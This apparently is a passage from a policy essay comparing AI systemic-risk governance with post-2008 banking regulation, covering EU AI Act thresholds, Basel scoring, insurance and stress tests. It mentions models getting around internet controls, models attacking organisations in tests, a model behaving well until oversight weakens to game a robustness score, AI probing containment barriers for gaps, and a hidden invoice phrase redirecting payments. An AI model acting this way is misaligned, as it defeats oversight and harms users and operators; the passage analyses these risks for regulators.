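Many irreversible actions take time or could be delayed. If a bank holds an agent's payments for an hour and staff need 15 minutes to notice and cancel a bad one, they can stop it, but a ten-minute hold would be too short. Nagaraj and Lee count such a delay as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. But the delay helps only if someone is watching, so the claim that only prevention works depends partly on how prevention is defined.

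Their conclusion still makes sense as advice to designers. If an action is both instant and irreversible, removing it or slowing it down is better than adding another monitor. This only works if models can't get around the restriction, and an action that a developer believes is impossible may only be difficult. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet.

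### Systems that pursue goals

AI systems might have goals, unlike a market, where only the participants have them. Kasirzadeh describes the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that systems with very different final goals would tend to adopt similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists such goals among its sources of risk. They have no obvious counterpart in the banking definitions.

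Barriers that contain an ordinary failure may not contain a system with goals like these. Suppose a system is surrounded by 20 barriers, each with a 5 percent chance of having a gap. A fault that reaches one barrier at random gets through 5 percent of the time. If the gaps are independent, a system that can test all 20 barriers finds at least one gap 64 percent of the time. A branching ratio measured from ordinary faults would therefore badly underestimate how far such a system could spread.

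Regulators have some experience with people who look for gaps, because banks have often moved risky business to wherever the rules were weakest. Nagaraj and Lee's approach to attackers could also apply, with the AI system as the attacker. However, regulators can fine bankers or have them prosecuted, and bankers need a functioning economy as much as anyone else. It's unclear what would deter an AI system with goals of its own, or whether future systems will have lasting goals.

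A decisive AI takeover is a more basic problem for the comparison, because one system could cause it without contagion. One reply is that even this system would need to act through computer networks, supply chains and power grids, so restricting any one AI system's access to them might slow it down.

Kasirzadeh compares the monitoring of accumulative AI risks to the way financial regulators track systemic risk, but she does not want to govern decisive risks as regulators govern banking. For decisive risks, she recommends centralized control similar to nuclear non-proliferation, including international monitoring of advanced AI development.

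### When nobody can repair the damage

In a panic, a central bank can act as a lender of last resort by lending to banks that can't borrow from anyone else. Like other financial rescues, this requires people and institutions that survive the crisis. After human extinction, nobody would be left to make payments, rebuild or write better rules.

The best reply is that a financial backstop can help reduce risk before a disaster. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that governments insure the AI risks that private insurers can't, and charge developers according to how much risk they create. The fees would go back to the industry to fund research on reducing those risks.

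Suppose a government estimated that a model had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. A fee of $100 million a year would match the expected damage, and the developer would have a reason to make the model safer even if nobody received a payout. A fee could work the same way for extinction, but the government would have to put a price on extinction and estimate its probability from very little evidence.

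The precedents also involve much smaller disasters than advanced AI might cause. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests copying the American insurance scheme for nuclear accidents. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry covers about another $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that such insurers can also study the risks and encourage safer designs, but does not claim they could fully replace regulation.

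A backstop could also make developers less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether a government might rescue the AI industry after a disaster because the economy or national security had come to depend on it. Developers who expected this would have less reason to buy insurance or avoid risks. Banks that expect a rescue create the same problem, so the comparison with finance holds here, as long as the disaster leaves a government able to help.

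### Rules for a technology that keeps changing

Many financial rules depend on numbers, such as how much capital a bank must hold. For AI, the right number may change before a rule takes effect. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to Hacker and colleagues, better training methods had called this threshold into question before the EU had properly implemented it. If the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a model just over the threshold today could be matched three years later with an eighth as many operations.

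Hacker and colleagues say that financial markets, unlike AI, operate within relatively well-defined limits of capital and regulation. The difference is real but easy to overstate, because new kinds of investment had also outgrown the financial rules before 2008.

One solution is to write rules that depend less on measuring what AI can do. A rule against agents holding the password to a company's main database doesn't need a new threshold every time models improve, whereas software that detects misuse has to keep up with them. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of an arms race between attackers and defenders. In their model, completely removing a dangerous option protects against attackers of any skill, but detection loses its value unless defenders keep investing in it. But in the model, more capable AI can also create new dangerous options, and each would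 need its own rule.

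## Deciding which models and companies are systemically important

A threshold such as the AI Act's 10^25 operations is useful only if it identifies the right models. Bank regulators faced a similar problem after 2008, when they had to decide which banks' failures would do the most damage to everyone else. They measured each bank's place in the financial system, whereas the AI Act classifies models mostly by what they can do.

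### How regulators score banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for bank regulation. The method in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* covers at least the 75 largest banks in the world and gives equal weight to five categories:

- **size**, meaning the bank's total exposures, such as loans and investments
- **interconnectedness**, which covers what the bank owes other financial firms, what they owe it, and the securities it has issued
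- **substitutability**, or how hard it would be for others to take over services such as processing payments
- **complexity**, for example large holdings of derivatives or of assets that are hard to value
- **cross-border activity**, meaning claims and debts outside the bank's home country

A bank's score in each category is its share of all the banks' total, measured in hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 3 percent of all exposures scores 300 for size. A bank with shares of 3, 2, 4, 1 and 2 percent in the five categories has an average score of 240.

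Banks that score above 130 go on the list of global systemically important banks and have to hold extra capital. The list is divided into bands 100 points wide, and higher bands require more capital. A bank that scores 240 falls in the second band and must hold extra capital equal to 1.5 percent of its risk-adjusted assets. A bank with $1 trillion in risk-adjusted assets would therefore need an extra $15 billion. Supervisors can also add a bank that scores too low, but the Basel Committee expects them to do this only in exceptional cases.

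The 2026 list of global systemically important banks has 29 banks. JPMorgan Chase is the only one that has to hold an extra 2.5 percent in capital, according to Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*. Regulators try to keep the next band, at 3.5 percent, empty to discourage banks from growing into it, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio explains in *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

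The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. It also treats each bank separately. If a hundred small banks all held the same risky mortgages, each would score close to zero, although they could all fail together. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list when it failed in 2023, and the American authorities still had to step in to protect depositors.

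### How the AI Act picks out models

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning from a model to the products that companies build on it.

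Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model can count as one "with systemic risk" in two ways. It can have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's training data, its abilities, and how many people and businesses use it.

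A common rule of thumb is that the number of training operations equals six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

The law could have relied more on reach. A compromise text that the Council of the EU discussed in 2023 set two thresholds, one for training computation and one for the number of business users. In the final law, only the computation threshold triggers an automatic presumption.

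Hacker and colleagues argue that passing the computing threshold shouldn't be enough to classify a model as having systemic risk, because the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. A very capable model with nearly perfect safeguards might not. This reading fits the definition, but it would make the threshold less useful as a simple rule, since developers could dispute the classification of each model.

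Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce those risks. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them detailed guidance. The Commission presumes that companies that sign and follow the Code comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The Code's five broad areas of concern are public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

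The Code singles out four specific risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but discrimination is not one of them. Hacker and colleagues regard this as a serious gap, even though companies still have to consider other risks. The Code also describes features that can make a risk worse, including high speed, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal. People who study cascades have similar concerns, but these features help describe a risk rather than decide which models the rules cover.

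The powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

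On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and independent evaluation, and others copyright and training data. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other organisations during tests. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model.

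### Counting users instead

The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, is a much simpler test. It applies to online platforms and search engines, however advanced their technology is.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web to answer questions. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026) says that OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly EU users of its search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. On the same day, the Commission designated Roblox, a gaming platform that had only about 46.6 million. With 2 million fewer users, Roblox would have avoided the extra duties without being noticeably safer.

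OpenAI has until January 2027 to make ChatGPT comply with the EU's rules for very large online search engines. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026), the company must assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to minors, elections and users' health. Independent auditors check this work each year, and fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

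Hacker and colleagues think the EU's Digital Services Act deals with systemic risk better than the newer AI Act, because it covers old technology as well as new and doesn't require an effect on the EU market. It mainly addresses harm that spreads among users, whereas the AI Act addresses harm that spreads from a model into other products. User numbers measure the first kind of spread reasonably well but the second poorly, because a patient may never know which model her hospital's software relies on.

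### Two invented models

Suppose one company trains a model with a trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^25 operations. Only 200 research institutes use it. Another company trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^23 operations. Software firms have built this smaller model into systems that prioritise hospital patients, check payments and schedule power stations.

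Applying the Basel method to AI requires some equivalent of each banking category. The shares in the table are invented, but the calculation is the one regulators use for banks.

| Basel category | Possible measure for AI | Large research model | Small embedded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Share of all AI use | 30 | 100 |
| Interconnectedness | Share of connections to other organisations' software | 10 | 400 |
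| Substitutability | Share of essential services that have no quick replacement for their AI | 10 | 500 (800 before a cap) |
| Complexity | Share of the engineering work it would take to replace every model | 30 | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | Share of use outside the developer's country | 20 | 200 |
| **Average score** | | **20** | **300** |
| Result under the Basel method | | Not on the list | On the list, in the second band |
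| Result under the AI Act's computing threshold | | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | No presumption, at 3 percent of the threshold |
| Result under the Digital Services Act | | Not covered | Not covered |

The Basel method and the AI Act each select a different one of the two models. The Digital Services Act selects neither, because neither is a platform or search engine.

The cap on substitutability lowers the embedded model's average from 360 to 300, which moves it down a band. The Basel Committee capped this category at 500 points because the category had raised the scores of banks that dominate payments and similar services more than intended. For AI, the cap would partly hide the reason to worry about the embedded model, which is that hospitals and power companies couldn't replace it quickly.

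The result also depends on what counts as size. If size meant a model's share of all training computation, and the research model accounted for 10 percent, its size score would be 1,000 and its average would be 214, enough to put it on the list. Anyone adapting the Basel method would therefore have to decide, before calculating any scores, how much raw capability should count.

The two methods also assume different kinds of failure. A bank hurts others mainly by failing to pay its debts or provide its services. If the research model stopped working, 200 institutes would lose a useful tool and little else would happen, but it might do enormous damage while working perfectly, for example by helping a user design a pathogen. The embedded model probably couldn't do that, but a bad update to it could disrupt hospitals, payments and electricity on the same day.

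The Commission might still be able to designate the embedded model under Annex XIII, since Article 51 mentions an equivalent "impact" as well as equivalent capabilities. However, Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which this model lacks. The Act's separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems would probably cover some of the model's uses, such as managing the electricity supply, once they take effect. But those rules apply to each product separately, so they don't address what would happen if all the products failed together.

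### Whether the AI Act overlooks interaction

Hacker and colleagues think it is a mistake to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models, because older and simpler models can also cause widespread harm. They note that people have used image generators well behind the state of the art to make fake nude pictures of others without consent.

Whether a risk counts as systemic depends largely on what it means for the risk to be "specific" to advanced capabilities. Suppose an older model raises an attacker's chance of success from 10 to 12 percent and a new one raises it to 30 percent. Hacker and colleagues think the law would count the new model's risk as systemic because it is much higher than the older model's. But if both models raised the chance to 30 percent, the new model's risk would not count, even though the public would be in more danger than with neither model.

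The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model can stop meeting the definition when better ones appear, even if thousands of products still depend on it. For now, any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have these capabilities, however old it is. But the Commission must update that threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. If it raised the threshold to 10^26, older models could lose the presumption while remaining just as widely used.

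Kolt and colleagues similarly argue that the Act's definition largely ignores how unpredictably harm can cascade through connected systems. They overstate this a little, because they quote the part of the definition that lists kinds of harm and leave out the requirement that the risk can spread across the value chain. Still, that requirement mainly covers common exposure, where a flaw passes from one model to the products built on it. It does much less to cover failures that pass between agents.

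Contagion would be hard to regulate by classifying models, because it depends on how people connect them. In the earlier example, letting agents message each other raised the branching ratio from 0.8 to 1.1, even though the model could be the same in both cases. A regulator who looked only at the model could not tell whether a large outbreak was possible.

The Basel method, which some critics prefer, has some of the same weaknesses as the AI Act's computing threshold. It counts a bank's links to other financial firms, which the threshold does not do for models, but it doesn't simulate how a failure would spread along those links. It also misses similar investments at different banks, just as the threshold misses models from different companies that make the same mistakes. The list of important banks was never meant to measure systemic risk by itself, and regulators use other tools, such as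 stress tests, to find some of these problems.

### Why regulators might start with capability

The best reason to use capability is that regulators can measure it, or a proxy for it, before anyone depends on a model. A developer can estimate how much computation training will use before it begins. At that point the model has no users or connections, so any score based on its place in the economy would be zero.

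Some of the danger comes before a model is released. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, so regulators who went by customer numbers would have had no reason to look at the research model involved.

Banking regulators can wait longer than AI regulators. They calculate the scores from banks' year-end accounts. BNP Paribas moved up a band in November 2026 and has until January 2028 to hold the extra capital. An AI developer might release and replace several models in that time. Kolt and colleagues' argument for acting before complete information is available therefore supports some kind of capability threshold, even though they criticise the Act's definition.

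According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Training computation predicts capability reasonably well among models developed in similar ways, but it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. It is a much weaker predictor of systemic risk, as the embedded model shows. Direct tests of what a model can do would help assess its capability but not its systemic risk.

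Hacker and colleagues accept that a threshold can be useful even if it doesn't define the risk correctly. It can give companies a clear rule, spare small firms expensive duties and let regulators concentrate on the most likely sources of danger. They want the law to define systemic risk first and then state separately which models must meet the extra requirements. A government could then regulate only the largest models without implying that the others are safe.

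Before release, capability is a better guide than dependence to which models need careful testing. Once hospitals and banks have adopted a model, regulators also need to know how many essential services rely on it and how quickly those services could switch to another model. The same recital allows thresholds to take account of how many users a model may affect, so adding a measure of dependence would fit the Act's stated aims. Someone would have to collect the data, though. Large banks publish the figures behind their Basel scores every year, but AI developers have no comparable duty to report who depends on their models.

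### Critical suppliers to finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets financial regulators designate technology companies as critical suppliers to the financial sector and oversee them directly. Regulators designated 19 in 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

No company that specialises in AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, was on the list as of 2 December 2026, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, said AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no date. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected the first designation "sooner rather than later".

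Britain has a similar system. In July 2026 it designated parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. None of these nine companies is mainly an AI developer. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that regulators oversee only the companies' services that matter to the whole financial sector.

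This makes it slightly harder to say whether any AI provider has been designated. Google develops some of the most advanced AI models, and both lists include its cloud business. But being listed as a cloud supplier doesn't necessarily bring a company's AI models under the same oversight.

Financial firms may already depend on AI suppliers enough to make some of those suppliers systemically important. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53 percent of the "high-materiality" systems at British financial firms (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). That figure doesn't show how concentrated the suppliers are. The risk would be much smaller if twenty AI companies each served a few firms than if one company served nearly all of them.

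These rules resemble the way regulators choose important banks more closely than the AI Act does, because they depend on how a supplier's failure would affect other firms. But they cover only finance, so the developer of the hypothetical embedded model could fall under them because of the model's role in payments, but not because of its roles in hospitals and power grids.

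## Choosing safeguards borrowed from financial regulation

A list of important models and companies is useful only if regulators require something of the firms on it. After 2008, bank regulators introduced or strengthened several safeguards that people have since proposed for AI. The collapses of Silicon Valley Bank in California and Credit Suisse in Switzerland in March 2023 were the hardest test so far of some of these safeguards.

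### Money set aside for losses

The world's largest banks must have both ordinary capital and long-term debt that regulators can cancel if the bank fails. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, capital of 5 and 10 of this debt. A loss of 8 uses up the capital and leaves the bank short by 3. Regulators can then cancel 8 of the debt, which covers the shortfall and gives the bank new capital of 5, without any loss to depositors or taxpayers.

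Mendonca and Baily (2026), in *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement*, argue that this approach has worked because far fewer American banks have failed since the reforms. That is weak evidence, since the debt requirement covers only the very largest banks and most banks that fail are small. The number of failures also doesn't reflect the size of the banks. The three large American banks that failed in the spring of 2023 held about $550 billion in assets, compared with about $370 billion at all 25 banks that failed in 2008, before adjusting for inflation.

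Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let it leave most of these losses out of its official capital, so it looked well capitalised until days before it failed. Deposit insurance didn't cover most of its deposits, which gave customers a good reason to withdraw their money quickly. A 2018 law had also led regulators to apply lighter rules to banks of its size.

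Credit Suisse was on the list of global systemically important banks and met its capital requirements. But after years of losses and scandals, customers withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of 2022, and the run resumed in March 2023. The Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS over a weekend, with large public guarantees. They also cancelled about 16 billion francs of bonds meant to absorb losses, although shareholders still received 3 billion francs from UBS. A Swiss court ruled in 2025 that the cancellation was unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

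Capital can absorb losses, but a bank can meet its capital requirement and still lose its customers' confidence in a few days. Anyone designing an equivalent safeguard for AI should likewise expect that a system can pass the required test and still be unsafe.

The most direct equivalent would be compulsory liability insurance, or bonds whose holders lose money if a developer's models cause certain kinds of damage. If a developer issued $1 billion of these bonds and investors saw a 2 percent chance each year of losing everything, they would want about $20 million a year in extra interest. The developer could reduce this cost by making its models safer. Bonds could also put a market price on each company's risk, which the AI industry lacks. But investors would have very few past incidents on which to base that price, and some of the damage could be irreversible even if the bonds paid out.

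Mendonca and Baily suggest replacing capital with redundancy, so that important AI providers would have to show that they have backup systems and that their customers could switch to another provider. If two providers are each down 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at once only 0.01 percent of the time. If a fifth of each one's downtime comes from a cloud company they share, both are down at once at least 0.2 percent of the time, which is at least 20 times as much. A regulator would therefore need to check what the backup has in common with the original.

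### Stress tests

American regulators began testing large banks against a severe recession in 2009, and publishing the results helped restore confidence in the banks that passed. But the tests can miss risks that their scenarios leave out. Silicon Valley Bank failed before its first compulsory test, and the main scenario for 2022 might not have exposed the bank's problem anyway, because the scenario assumed that interest rates would fall.

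Mendonca and Baily propose that financial firms using AI for critical work should have to show that they could cope with scenarios such as the failure of a major cloud provider, a legal restriction on a widely used model, or a disruption to chip supplies. The firms would all need to face the same scenario at once, because each firm's plan might be sensible on its own but rely on the same backup as the others.

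A reverse stress test starts with a bad outcome and works back to what could cause it, so testers don't have to guess the right scenario. They might start with a region where no hospital can schedule operations for three days. For that to happen, the hospitals' AI model and its backup would both have to fail, and staff would have to be unable to schedule by hand. Testers can check whether the model and the backup run in the same data centre and when staff last practised scheduling by hand, even if nobody knows how likely the model is to fail.

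### Circuit breakers and separate modules

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far. The five-second pause in the flash crash of 2010 is the best example in its favor, but the wider record is mixed. In March 2020, American exchanges halted all share trading for 15 minutes on four days, and prices kept falling between the halts. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had closed the market early on two of its first four days. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the halt.

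A company could similarly stop its agents if they make too many payments in an hour or suddenly start contacting unfamiliar systems. This would work best for failures that build up over many steps, since a pause comes too late for an action that is instant and irreversible. China's experience also suggests that agents might rush to act before a known limit is reached. If purchasing agents learned that medicine orders would freeze once stocks fell below a certain level, each would have a reason to order early.

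Dividing a system into modules limits how far a failure can spread. Since 2019, Britain's largest banks have had to keep ordinary customers' deposits separate from investment banking. No major British bank has collapsed since then, so the rule has not had a proper test. The separation can also hinder a rescue. When HSBC bought Silicon Valley Bank's British arm in 2023, the government exempted HSBC from some of these rules so that it could provide funding.

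Modules are easier to justify for AI agents. In a fleet of 4,000 agents with a branching ratio of 1.1, a large outbreak reaches about 700 of them. If the company splits the fleet into 20 groups of 200 with no links between them, the same kind of outbreak reaches about 35 agents in one group. But a bad update to a shared model would still reach all 20 groups.

### Plans for shutting down

Large banks write "living wills", which explain how the authorities could close them without a panic. Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse both collapsed in 2023, and neither collapse went according to such a plan. Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first plan only about three months earlier, and the authorities found no acceptable buyer over the first weekend. The Swiss authorities had a plan for Credit Suisse but feared that using it would frighten markets elsewhere.

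Writing the plan can still help, because the company has to find out what depends on what. An AI developer would list the services that rely on each model, keep an older version ready to run, and decide which customers get service back first. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) notes that some developers' early safety policies included commitments to pause or halt development in certain circumstances. Anthropic replaced those commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports in its 2026 policy, which Mehta thinks makes a formal shutdown plan more necessary.

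### Limits on concentration

International rules generally stop a bank from lending more than a quarter of its core capital to any one borrower. Mendonca and Baily want a similar limit on how much a financial firm can rely on one AI provider. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 88 percent of the business market for large language models.

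With so few providers, limiting each customer's reliance on any one of them could expose every customer to all of them, just as Haldane and May's diversified banks all held the same assets. If every firm divided its work equally among those three companies, a fault at one provider would disrupt a third of every firm's work, instead of all the work at a third of the firms. That is probably better if firms can manage at two-thirds capacity, and worse if each firm needs every part of its work to function.

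A limit on the provider's total share of essential services would address the concentration itself, but someone would then have to decide which hospitals or banks couldn't buy the model they preferred.

### Rules that tighten in a boom

The countercyclical buffer is extra capital that banks build up when lending grows quickly and can use in a downturn. It usually ranges from 0 to 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-adjusted assets. British regulators cut theirs from 1 percent to zero when the pandemic began in March 2020, so that banks could keep lending. American regulators had kept theirs at zero in the good years, so they had nothing to release.

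Meng and Chen estimate that AI could make extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger, which they describe as significant compared with this buffer. However, their range is a percentage of the loss, while the buffer is a percentage of assets, so the comparison depends on the size of the loss. If a crisis would normally cost a bank 4 percent of its risk-adjusted assets, AI would add between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points, which a full buffer would cover. If the crisis would normally cost 10 percent, AI would add up to 5.4 points, which could exceed a full buffer.

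For AI, the equivalent of a financial boom would be a period when models improve unusually fast. Mehta has made the most detailed proposal for rules that would tighten in such a period.

### An early-warning system for advanced AI

Mehta, a researcher at MATS Research, presented the proposal in July 2026. It covers models that developers use internally for research, testing and production. Developers often use their most capable models this way before releasing them, and few laws apply until release. The proposal has two layers, one for reporting dangers and one for deciding how strict a developer's safeguards should be.

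In the reporting layer, developers' own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report four kinds of finding:

- dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons
- signs that a model is escaping control, for example by copying itself or avoiding oversight
- security breaches, including the theft of a model
- flaws in a model's goals, including hidden "backdoors"

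A government coordinator would rank the reports by severity and send each to a working group of experts independent of the developer. The groups would agree on responses in advance, such as disconnecting a model from the network or revoking its access, and could take extreme cases to the US National Security Council. Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, receive the reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate them. Neither agency can require such reports, so the system would start as a voluntary pilot.

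The coordinator would also look for patterns that no single developer could see. One trigger is a jailbreak that works on models from two or more companies within one reporting period. Another is several companies crossing the same danger threshold at about the same time. This is the most clearly macroprudential part of the proposal because it addresses common exposure, which separate company audits would miss.

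The second layer uses three measures. Effective Compute-at-Risk is meant to measure how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the computation used in training by the model's autonomy and reach, each scored from 0 to 1 relative to the highest level in the industry. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours people have spent attacking the model to find flaws, giving less weight to hours from testers who work for the developer or have limited access. The Alignment Robustness Score rates how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, also from 0 to 1.

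Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical research agent, Model X, whose training took 3 × 10^26 operations. Its autonomy is probably about 0.7 and its reach about 0.15. But the developer has not fully disclosed which tools it can use, so the coordinator takes the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25. The incomplete disclosure therefore raises the result from 3.15 × 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^25, which puts the model in the strictest tier.

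| Measure | Model X | Mark for the strictest tier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | 6.4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 or more | In the strictest tier |
| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | 588 | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
| Alignment Robustness Score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Not consistent enough |

Testers have spent 1,680 hours on Model X, but the developer's own staff spent 1,200 of those, which count as only 360. The developer needs another 412 weighted hours. Independent testers with full access could supply them in 412 hours, while testers with the limited access that Mehta gives a government institute would need 1,030. This weighting would give developers a reason to grant outsiders more access. Until an independent evaluation is complete, Model X could not write to the company's software pipeline, gain users or tools, or send data to destinations outside an approved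 list.

Requirements would also tighten for everyone when a "Capability Surge Index" rose. The index tracks how quickly total Compute-at-Risk is growing at the most important developers, along with test scores and newly crossed danger thresholds. The coordinator would have to respond to it publicly but could decide how much to tighten. A dangerous test result could trigger stricter controls immediately, even if the index had not risen.

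Mehta's measures of autonomy and reach seem to undermine this index because both are relative to the industry's leader. If every model became twice as autonomous, every autonomy score would stay the same. A model that didn't change would even appear less dangerous as others overtook it. The test scores might detect the increase, but Compute-at-Risk would reflect only the growth in training computation. Measuring autonomy and reach on a fixed scale would solve this.

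The robustness score has a different weakness. A model that behaves well until oversight weakens and then turns against its operators might get an excellent score, because it would have every reason to behave consistently in tests. Mehta hopes that the score would help expose such a model.

Mehta acknowledges that the numbers are illustrative and that the measures could give false assurance. AI has no balance sheet to audit, and its capabilities can change within weeks, while credit booms last years. To address this, Mehta proposes testing the system in exercises, such as a simulated theft of a model by an employee, and measuring how long people take to respond. Nobody has run these exercises yet, so the proposal is best read as a design to try out.

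### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt and colleagues offer three principles for deciding when to use safeguards like these. Regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale. They should keep adapting the rules as evidence arrives. And they should set thresholds for action that suit a complex system, which may mean acting on incomplete information, such as the interim results of a safety test.

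The argument for acting early is that damage can compound during a delay, while the cost of a precaution usually grows at a steady rate. Suppose a suspected fault, if real, has done $1 million of damage, and the total will double every day until a $10 million pause stops it. An investigation would take a week to show whether the fault is real. If it is, the damage would by then have reached $128 million, and the pause would still be needed. Pausing immediately is cheaper on average if the chance that the fault is real exceeds about 7 percent. If the damage grew by only $1 million a day, that chance would have to exceed about 59 percent.

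Large-scale oversight may have to be automated, because people can't check thousands of connected systems by hand. Kolt and colleagues accept that automation has its own risks. To keep regulation adaptable, they prefer broad standards to detailed rules that try to foresee everything. Broad standards stay useful longer, but they give companies more room to dispute what is required.

The principles work best when a precaution imposes little burden. Kolt and colleagues give the example of adding safeguards after a worrying test result, which is about equally burdensome regardless of who else does it. Switching off a model that many firms depend on is different, because it can itself cause cascading failures.

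### A fault in a model that serves thousands of firms

Suppose 5,000 firms use a model to process invoices and pay suppliers. A researcher at the developer finds that a certain phrase hidden in an invoice can make the model send the payment to the wrong account.

At first, perhaps only the developer would know about the fault. A customer might notice one missing payment but could not tell that others had the same problem. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but a fault that has not yet done harm may not count as one. Mehta's system would not necessarily help either, because its first phase covers only internal models. Regulators might also have no list of the 5,000 firms.

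The developer could stop the fault by switching the model off for everyone within minutes, unless customers had downloaded their own copies. Each firm could stop its own agents, but only once it knew about the fault. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, but a formal decision would probably take longer. In practice, the decision would rest mostly with the developer, which would lose money and face lawsuits if it admitted the problem.

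The programming tool Cursor is an example of how much discretion developers have over withdrawing their models. In August 2026, OpenAI told Cursor's owner, SpaceX, that it planned to withdraw its models on 12 November because it was not confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It later extended the deadline and then agreed to keep them available, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI gave more than two months' notice in this commercial dispute, but a withdrawal over a security fault might give customers only a few hours.

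If the service stops, perhaps 3,000 of the firms could go back to older software or pay invoices by hand. The other 2,000 plan to switch to a second provider, which has spare capacity for only 500. Each firm's plan would work if no other firm were switching, but because they all switch at once, 1,500 can't pay their suppliers. Any suppliers with little cash may then be unable to pay their own staff.

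Leaving the model on could be the better choice for a while. If it handles 10 million payments a day and accidentally misdirects 1 in 100,000, a one-day halt would delay 10 million payments to protect 100. But that rate could rise within hours once criminals learned the phrase. The developer therefore has a reason to keep the fault secret while it works on a repair, even though its customers have reason to want to know immediately.

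The developer has options between a full halt and doing nothing. It could return everyone to last month's version, if that version lacks the fault, or let the model prepare payments but require a person to send them. It could also hold payments to new accounts for a day. These options require preparation, including an older version that still works, staff who can approve payments, and a way to reach every customer. Drawing up a shutdown plan and running a system-wide stress test would show in advance whether these exist, and would have exposed the second provider's lack of capacity.

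### What the safeguards could cost

False alarms would be common if the coordinator watched many indicators. If it checked 20 indicators weekly and each check had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, it would get about ten a year. If each one stopped a widely used model, companies would soon lobby to abolish the system. The first response to an alarm should therefore usually be less disruptive, such as extra tests or tighter limits on what agents can do.

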